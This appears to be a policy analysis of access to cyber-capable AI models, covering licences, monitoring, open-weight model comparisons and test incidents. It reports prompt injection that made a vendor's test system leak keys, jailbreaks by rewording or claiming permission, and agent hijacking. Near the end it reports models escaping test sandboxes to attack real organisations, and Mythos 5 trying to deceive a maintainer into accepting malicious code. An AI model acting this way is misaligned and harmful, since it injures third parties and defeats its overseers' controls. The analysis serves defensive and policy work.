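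Many isolated customers would refuse to hand over the text of their logs, because they chose an air gap to keep this kind of information inside. They could instead release only categories and counts, as some hosted customers now do when the provider's software checks records in the customer's own storage. Isolated customers would have to run that software on site. The developer could also send a reviewer with the right clearance to read the full log there. Either way, the developer would learn about misuse too late to stop it.

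### Licences that expire

Developers could regain some ability to cut off an isolated customer by issuing licences that expire. The sealed software would run only with a current licence signed by the developer, and someone would bring in a new one before the old one ran out. If each licence lasted 90 days and the customer renewed every 30, each new licence would arrive with 60 days left on the old one. A developer that lost confidence in the customer would stop renewing, and the model would shut down within 90 days. This is much slower than revoking hosted access, which ends at the next request. Expiry also would not disable weights that someone had already extracted from the machine.

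The developer could also refuse to renew the licence until the customer had handed over a complete set of its logs.

An isolated machine can't get the date from an outside server, and a customer who controls its clock could set it back. To enforce a licence's expiry date, the hardware would need a protected clock. Alternatively, the licence could cover a fixed amount of work, such as 500 million tokens, which the machine counts as it runs. It would have to keep this count in hardware that can only count upwards, or the customer could lower it by restoring an old backup.

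Defenders have good reason to dislike expiring licences, because a courier might be late with a renewal during an attack, or the developer might go out of business. The Defense Department objected to the possibility that Anthropic could stop Claude from working, and an expiring licence would deliberately create that possibility. Bot Mutiny reported that the appeals court's majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. On that reading, a supplier's power to let a licence lapse might count against it, although the department could agree to an expiry date in the contract.

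A longer licence would reduce the risk of an accidental shutdown but would also give a dishonest customer more time with the model. The developer could instead give spare licences to a third party, such as a national cybersecurity agency, to release in an emergency. The agency would then have to decide whether a customer the developer no longer trusted should keep the model.

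## How well provider monitoring separates attackers from defenders

A developer that installs its model on an isolated network can no longer monitor how customers use it. How much protection this removes depends on how many attackers the monitoring catches and how quickly. The safeguards that stop attackers also sometimes block defenders' legitimate work.

### Attackers Anthropic has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its ordinary commercial models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

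| Attacker | Use of Claude | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Searched for leaked passwords and keys, broke in and copied data | Stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider and reached an airline's passenger records |
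| Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | Looked for unknown flaws in security products and wrote exploits | Broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Developed an exploit for WordPress, a program for running websites | Got into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |
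| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Stole one AI vendor's keys to several providers' models |

All five had done damage by the time Anthropic cut them off. The hacktivist used stolen API keys for a month, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. The break-ins were much faster. In one, the affiliates took about three hours to turn a single stolen login token into full control of a company's cloud systems. To stop that attack, Anthropic would have had to notice it and act the same morning.

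Stopping an attacker late still helps. One of the Changsha group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month and would presumably have kept producing them. Anthropic also passed information to the authorities and, in the ShinyHunters case, to victims, who could then start repairing the damage. If the attackers had been using an offline copy, no provider could have stopped them or passed on that information.

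It is harder to tell how much of this success came from monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of misuse: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. For a set of cases it published in March 2025, Anthropic used classifiers together with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations and pick out patterns. In its 2026 reports on ShinyHunters and the Changsha group, the company says it banned the accounts but doesn't explain what led it to them. If a partner supplied the first clue, Anthropic's monitoring had missed the attack, although its records may still have helped investigators work out what the attackers did.

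### Attackers who never appear in the reports

In an August report on misuse, Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" but acknowledged that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Outsiders can't check that judgement from the cases Anthropic publishes, because they don't know how many attackers it missed.

The number of bans does not show how well a provider separates attackers from defenders. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About 560 of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The count does not reveal what share of malicious accounts Anthropic caught, which would be 90% if there were 924 in total but 10% if there were 8,320. A rise in bans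 next year could mean better detection or more attackers. The total also does not show how many honest users Anthropic banned by mistake.

The published cases are also a poor guide to the typical attacker. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Long campaigns are probably overrepresented too, since monitoring has many more chances to detect an attacker who sends thousands of requests over a month than one who asks for a single exploit and closes the account.

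Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models during this period, and it says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber work. That is encouraging, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos went to a limited number of approved organisations, and Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by the end of August. Attackers were also getting good results from weaker models that were easier to obtain.

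A lack of detected attacks also does not prove that only approved people used the restricted models. If an outsider got into a Mythos customer's account and used it for ordinary programming, a misuse filter would have nothing to detect. Anthropic does report one violation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, a case of illicit distillation.

### Stolen accounts and attempts to reach restricted models

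Anthropic says that some groups have tried to reach restricted models by targeting AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

After attacking hotel-booking and financial companies, the extortionist in the table hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated test system would read, and the system revealed the API keys it held. The attacker used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and others, and targeted about 30 AI companies with similar methods. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to it, and Anthropic says they all failed.

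This is some evidence that Anthropic protects its unreleased models well. But the attacker succeeded against the vendor, and every key Anthropic describes in this case came from a customer's systems. In a trusted-access programme with hundreds of members, an attacker could try to steal keys from any member's systems.

A stolen key also hides the thief's identity, because the provider records the thief's requests as coming from the honest customer who owns the key. The French-speaking hacktivist switched among many stolen keys so that the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal ones.

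A provider can sometimes notice when a customer's API key starts being used differently. If a shop normally uses its key for a customer-service chatbot and the key is suddenly used to reverse-engineer firewall software, something is probably wrong. The same activity on a security firm's key may be routine work, so monitoring for unusual activity is least useful for the customers who have access to the most dangerous models.

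To make these accounts harder to steal, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users since 1 September to log in with a hardware security key, a small device the user must have at hand. A criminal with only a stolen password can't get in, though one who already controls the user's computer might. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber adds a second obstacle.

Neither measure helps if the approved customer is the attacker, and a record of legitimate security work does not rule that out. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. Two of the Changsha operators were university students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. Much of the group's work would have looked normal at a security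 laboratory. Its agents examined the software of network devices, guessed where the flaws were, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies. The clearest sign of bad intent was that the group also attacked other people's systems.

### How often safeguards stop legitimate work

When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that while it adjusted its automated monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals.

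Measurements of the problem are scarce and easy to misread. Campbell, Kale and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused about 12% of legitimate requests from a student defense competition. OpenAI's own test, which uses only requests for advanced attack work, gives a far more dramatic result. OpenAI reported these results, shown here per 1,000 requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed | Requests not completed |
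|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 15 | 985 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 573 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 950 | 50 |

Blue access removes the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model, but this unlocks only five more of every 1,000 test requests, because Sol was trained to refuse nearly all the others. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, would therefore gain very little from looser filters and need a differently trained model. The test is a poor guide to everyday defensive work such as code review, where Blue users may notice a much bigger difference. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive tasks.

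A refusal is wrong only if the person asking had a legitimate purpose, which the test doesn't measure. A thief might also send many of the 985 requests in the first row, so refusing them isn't always a mistake. The Red model reaches 95% by answering almost everyone, so the figure doesn't show how well it recognises defenders. OpenAI therefore has to separate attackers from defenders mainly by deciding who gets access and watching what they do with it.

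OpenAI's announcement included a testimonial from an early customer, the security firm SpecterOps. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so his account does not show how much the refusals alone had slowed the work. OpenAI also chose which testimonials to publish.

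OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within the limits a researcher had set. The test gives the model a hard task and surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke the limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations.

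This is a large improvement for honest customers, who have less reason to fear that the model will attack the wrong machine. Their agents also behave like intruders less often, and so set off fewer alarms. But the user sets the limits, so a criminal could list a victim's servers as authorised targets, and a perfectly obedient model would attack only those.

As these models improve, a provider does more harm by missing an attacker, or by wrongly blocking a maintainer who would have used the model to fix flaws. Shao reported that researchers exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws with GPT-6 Cyber as they had with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. However, Riley reports that Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models, found the specialised GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general GPT-6 Astra, except that Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If so, much of an attacker's gain from access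 to Cyber would come from its refusing fewer requests.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, customers send 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

There are 1,000 malicious requests, so the filter catches 950 and misses 50. There are 9,999,000 legitimate requests, and 1% of those is 99,990. The provider gets 100,940 flags in total, of which 950 are real:

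950 ÷ 100,940 ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests is malicious. If each flag took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 8,400 hours, of which about 79 would be spent on malicious requests. If the filter blocked every request it flagged, it would block about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

The provider could make the filter less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". The company relies on several layers of protection instead.

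A second check on the flagged requests can greatly reduce false alarms. If it confirms 80% of the real attacks among them and only 2% of the false alarms, the provider is left with 760 real cases and about 2,000 false ones, so more than a quarter of the remaining flags are real. However, missed attacks rise from 50 to 240.

A second check works only if it uses information the first did not. If the first filter wrongly flags a legitimate exploit because it contains attack code, another filter that reads the same text will probably flag it too. Information about the account's past behaviour or the owner of the target would be more useful. Cross-request monitoring can supply some of this.

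The 1% figure is also an average, and the rate of false alarms would vary between users. A company that mostly asks for help with spreadsheets might never see one, while a malware analyst might see them all day. In the student competition, the models refused about a third of requests for malware analysis and none for log analysis. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its filter rarely makes mistakes even if security teams found it almost unusable.

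### How vetting changes the sum

Vetting lets a provider treat groups of users differently. To continue the illustration, suppose vetted users send 9 million of the 10 million requests but only 100 of the 1,000 malicious ones. Everyone else sends the other 1 million requests, including 900 malicious ones. The provider uses the same filter for both groups.

| | Vetted users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
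| Requests | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious requests | 100 | 900 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 95 | 855 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 89,999 | 9,991 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 0.1% | about 7.9% |

About 1 flag in 13 among unvetted users is now correct, which makes far better use of reviewers' time. Among vetted users, about 1 in 950 is correct. The filter still recognises attacks just as well, but so few vetted users are attackers that nearly all the flags in this group fall on honest people.

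If the provider gave vetted users trusted access by turning the filter off for them, it would wrongly flag 9,991 legitimate requests instead of 99,990, a cut of 90%. It would also miss 145 malicious requests instead of 50. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each missed request could do. The additional 95 would come from people using a model that refuses less, so they might do more damage than the 50 missed with the filter on for everyone.

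A provider could let flagged requests from vetted users through, check them afterwards, and suspend an account if several signs suggested an attack. A hospital could then continue its work during a false alarm, but a real attacker could also continue until the provider had finished checking.

The result also depends on how well the vetting works. If criminals stole enough vetted accounts to send 500 malicious requests instead of 100, turning off the filter would let all 500 through. Customers who protect their keys therefore make it safer for the provider to loosen its filters.

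### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the share of attacks that providers fail to notice. Checking a random sample of requests would not reveal it. In the first illustration, the 50 missed attacks are among about 9.9 million unflagged requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 198,000 of those requests, on average, to find one attack.

A provider could test its monitoring better by hiring outside testers to imitate attackers. The testers would open accounts or simulate the use of stolen ones, attack practice systems over several weeks, and keep their own record of what they did. The provider's monitoring staff would not know which accounts the testers were using. The provider could then measure how many attacks its staff noticed, how long detection took, and how far the testers got. The testers would have to use a range of methods, because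 a filter might catch a noisy attack within an hour but miss a slow one entirely.

Police and incident responders could supply another check, because they sometimes find evidence on a seized or hacked machine that the attacker used a particular AI model. If they found 50 such attacks on their own and the provider had already noticed 30, that would suggest the provider detects about 60% of attacks. The estimate would be too high if the attacks that police and responders find are also the easiest for the provider to spot.

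Wrongful blocking is easier to measure because it is more common. Security teams could volunteer a sample of real, authorised requests, and independent reviewers could count the wrongful blocks. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 requests would produce about 100 mistakes, enough to show which tasks are wrongly blocked most often. The results would need to separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter, and ordinary users from Blue and Red ones. They should also include the time each team lost, since a refused question may delay a team by a minute, while an account suspended during a break-in could delay it by days.

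OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards against an attack it already understood, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. It has not run the same safeguards on the requests that Hugging Face's investigators sent afterwards, which other safeguards had blocked. That test would be more informative. Stopping the intruders while letting the investigators work would be good evidence for the developers' side, whereas stopping both would support the defenders' complaint that filters can't tell attackers from defenders.

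Providers would also need to find out what attackers do after a ban. A banned attacker may give up, steal another key or move to a different model. If most resume their attacks within a day, providers who judge by the number of bans would greatly overestimate the benefit of catching more attackers.

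## How much open-weight models weaken the case for restriction

Defenders who want offline copies of restricted models often point out that an attacker banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider monitoring its use. If open-weight models are about as capable as restricted ones, withholding the restricted ones hardly slows attackers, but it leaves a power company with an isolated network unable to use them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing computer systems instead. Whether that is right depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones and how much defenders can fix before they catch up.

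### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of this kind, in July 2026. AISI matched two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models that had scored about the same, and counted the months between their release dates.

One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest would normally require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5,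 which was five months older.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack without help. It used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models for hacking even when it was new.

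AISI estimated from these results a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so even a complete attack would not show that a model could break into a well-run bank. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined criminal might.

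Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repetition won't help with a step the model is incapable of completing.

### Later measurements

A lag in months does not show how much better the newest closed models are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. The test gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an exploit it can build. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, so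 in June vetted defenders had a much better tool than anyone could download. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

They did repeat it within months. CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench in July. In August, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which had practised hacking in controlled environments during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model risky enough to delay the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. So even a company that publishes its weights accepted the argument for giving defenders a head start, though only a short one.

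Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes, less than half the space GLM-5.2's need, so attackers and defenders need less hardware to run GLM-5.3.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

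Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gave the scores for one of the networks. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the differences, so they don't show that Kimi is better.

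| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

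Closed models had meanwhile improved again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin.

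### Which model an attacker would choose

These comparisons probably understate how useful open-weight models are to criminals compared with closed ones. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models without the filters that a criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past.

Open-weight models have much weaker safeguards. Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. If failures cost as much as successes, a criminal who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per break-in. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against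 Claude's. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the two governments' tests of similar models support the same conclusion.

Many attackers don't need the best model. Uren describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models he had permission and reworded his requests the few times they objected. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own computer. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* adds that a single difficult task rarely holds up criminal groups. A private agent of moderate ability could help them with many stages of an attack.

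This is a good reason not to expect restrictions on the strongest models to reduce ordinary break-ins. It applies less to the harm the developers most want to prevent, which is attackers finding large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. Open-weight models still trail the strongest models at finding such flaws, although Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers without Mythos could already find many of the bugs it was finding.

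AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, attacks would have increased sooner, but not on an entirely new scale. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month or so after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If he is right, a leaked offline copy would do less damage than the developers fear.

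Later that month, a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, including one in GitLab, became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. The disclosures do not settle the matter. A rise in known flaws could mean that defenders are searching harder, and the count does not show which models found them. A month was also little time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice.

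### How a head start works

The developers reply to Uren that the restrictions are meant only to buy defenders time. A head start protects a computer from a given flaw only if someone finds the flaw, the software's maker writes a fix, and the computer's owner installs it before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives its first partners access | 0 |
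| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 8 |
| Late August | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 20 |
| November | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 30 |

The length of the partners' head start depends on which open-weight model counts as comparable. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 is similarly strong to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which gives the first partners about 20 weeks. For long attacks on whole networks, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. In either case, the organisations that joined in June had eight weeks less than the first group. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but by its own assessment at least one had them in under three months.

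Suppose a partner finds a flaw in a hospital scanner's software in week 4, the scanner's maker releases a fix in week 12, and GLM-5.3 arrives in week 20. A hospital that installs the fix in week 14 is protected six weeks before the model arrives. Another hospital, which updates its scanners only twice a year, installs the fix in week 30 and is exposed for ten weeks, although the partner found the flaw early and the maker fixed it promptly.

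Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and fixing them, rather than finding them. In June it announced that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it didn't say how many had been fixed. The number fixed matters more for judging the head start. If maintainers could fix 500 a week, for example, they would need 20 weeks to fix 10,000, which is the whole lead over GLM-5.3, and users would still have to install the fixes. Anthropic says many partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which should speed up the fixing, but the model keeps finding more flaws too.

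API-only access also denies some defenders part of the head start it is supposed to give them. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access favours large companies while leaving independent maintainers of open-source software exposed to automated attacks. Defenders on isolated networks can install fixes for commercial products that someone else has searched for vulnerabilities, but nobody can use an API-only model to search the custom control software that a power company keeps inside its network.

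### When a published fix helps attackers

Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive it in an update, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox.

The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A Firefox user who merely opened the attacker's web page would have had a file stolen from their computer. The fastest attack took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total on preparing and testing the method. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after they had spent about as much.

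To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. Mozilla repaired that flaw in its next release, which should make further attacks harder. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

A defender's head start on a flaw from early access can end weeks before an equally good open-weight model appears. Once the corrected code is public, attackers may need only a weaker model, because the fix helps it find the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but a hospital usually can't replace the software on its scanners that often.

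Each stronger closed model also gives defenders a new head start. GLM-5.3 may have ended the lead that Mythos Preview gave them, but in December no open-weight model in AISI's tests had matched GPT-6 Astra on the hardest network. Restricting the newest models can therefore still give defenders several months to deal with the flaws that only those models can find. The argument is much weaker for a model from April, because by December a criminal could have downloaded a similar open-weight model instead of stealing it.

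### Training a rival on a model's answers

Developers can still use API access to distill a model, which means training a rival model on its answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If the agencies are right, API access has helped shorten the defenders' lead.

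Customers can use a model's answers to train a rival model, which weakens the claim that keeping a model on a server contains its abilities. Offline copies would not necessarily be safer, though. A provider can look for accounts that send suspiciously many requests and close them, but someone with an offline copy could collect answers day and night without the developer knowing. A sealed machine that limits the number of tokens would reduce this risk, as would giving copies only to a few customers with no interest in building a rival model.

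Distillation's contribution is uncertain. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Another possible explanation for GLM-5.3's hacking skill is Z.ai's practice environments, where a model can learn from whether its exploits work.

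Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public, yet open-weight models caught up with it after about the usual delay, so withholding its answers did not obviously lengthen the lag. Rivals may still have distilled other American models that were publicly available. In June, Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive leading model. Any such shortage has not stopped Moonshot from matching June's best closed models within about five months.

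### Relying on Chinese models

All the open-weight models in AISI's comparisons are Chinese. A defender who can't use an American model offline may therefore depend on a Chinese one, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. These are not security teams, so the report is better evidence that Chinese models are popular in general than that many defenders rely on them.

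Running a Chinese model offline removes some of the risk, because a machine with no outside connection can't send a hospital's records to Beijing. But isolation doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to overlook certain flaws or to write fixes with subtle weaknesses. Testing might not reveal such training, although a team could reduce the risk by having another developer's model check the work.

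The published tests have found more ordinary problems. CAISI studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent will read. This is a serious danger for a team whose agent examines files left by an intruder. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, but when CAISI's own system kept refining its attacks, it hijacked GLM-5.2 sooner than the closed American models. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. A defender would need to confine such a model carefully before giving it access to working systems, even if the developer meant well.

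The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. A ban without a replacement would be hardest on isolated networks. A power company would lose the strongest models it could run on such a network, while the criminals attacking it would keep using them. An American open-weight model would replace them. Attackers could download it too, but they would gain little if an equally capable Chinese model was already public.

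A developer that did not want to publish its weights could offer such customers a locked copy of an older model that open-weight models had already caught up with. The developer would still risk its trade secrets, and the copy might be better than its open-weight rivals in ways the tests had missed. But stealing it would add much less to attackers' abilities than stealing a new model, and the power company would no longer have to choose between a Chinese model and none.

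## What remote access means for outside safety testers

Outside evaluators usually test a new model through an API before its developer releases it. A locked copy of an older model would be of little use to them, though it might satisfy a power company. Testing through an API requires at least one connection to the outside world, and evaluators see only what the API returns.

The model's commands run inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into an imitation company network inside the sandbox and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The test needs no link except the one between the model and the sandbox, but in 2026 models in several tests reached the open internet and attacked real people and organisations.

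### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running itself. According to Paubox (2026), a company that sells secure email, the models were working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym in an isolated research environment. They found a way onto the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the tasks.

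OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude reached the internet from a test environment built by Irregular and broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

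In one of Irregular's tests, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

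AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the maintainer reviewing it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

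AISI's rate, about 1 run in 12, is far higher than Irregular's, but the two measure different things. AISI counted actions that went beyond the test's scope even if they failed, and it allowed internet access in every run. Its challenge was also hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the challenge appear impossible within the rules. The difficulty and the faulty prompt don't fully explain the out-of-scope actions, because some models took them even when they had everything they needed.

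The incidents took very different lengths of time to come to light:

| Test | When the activity happened | Who noticed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenge | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| Claude in Irregular's environment, three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| Claude in the same partner's environment, a fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |

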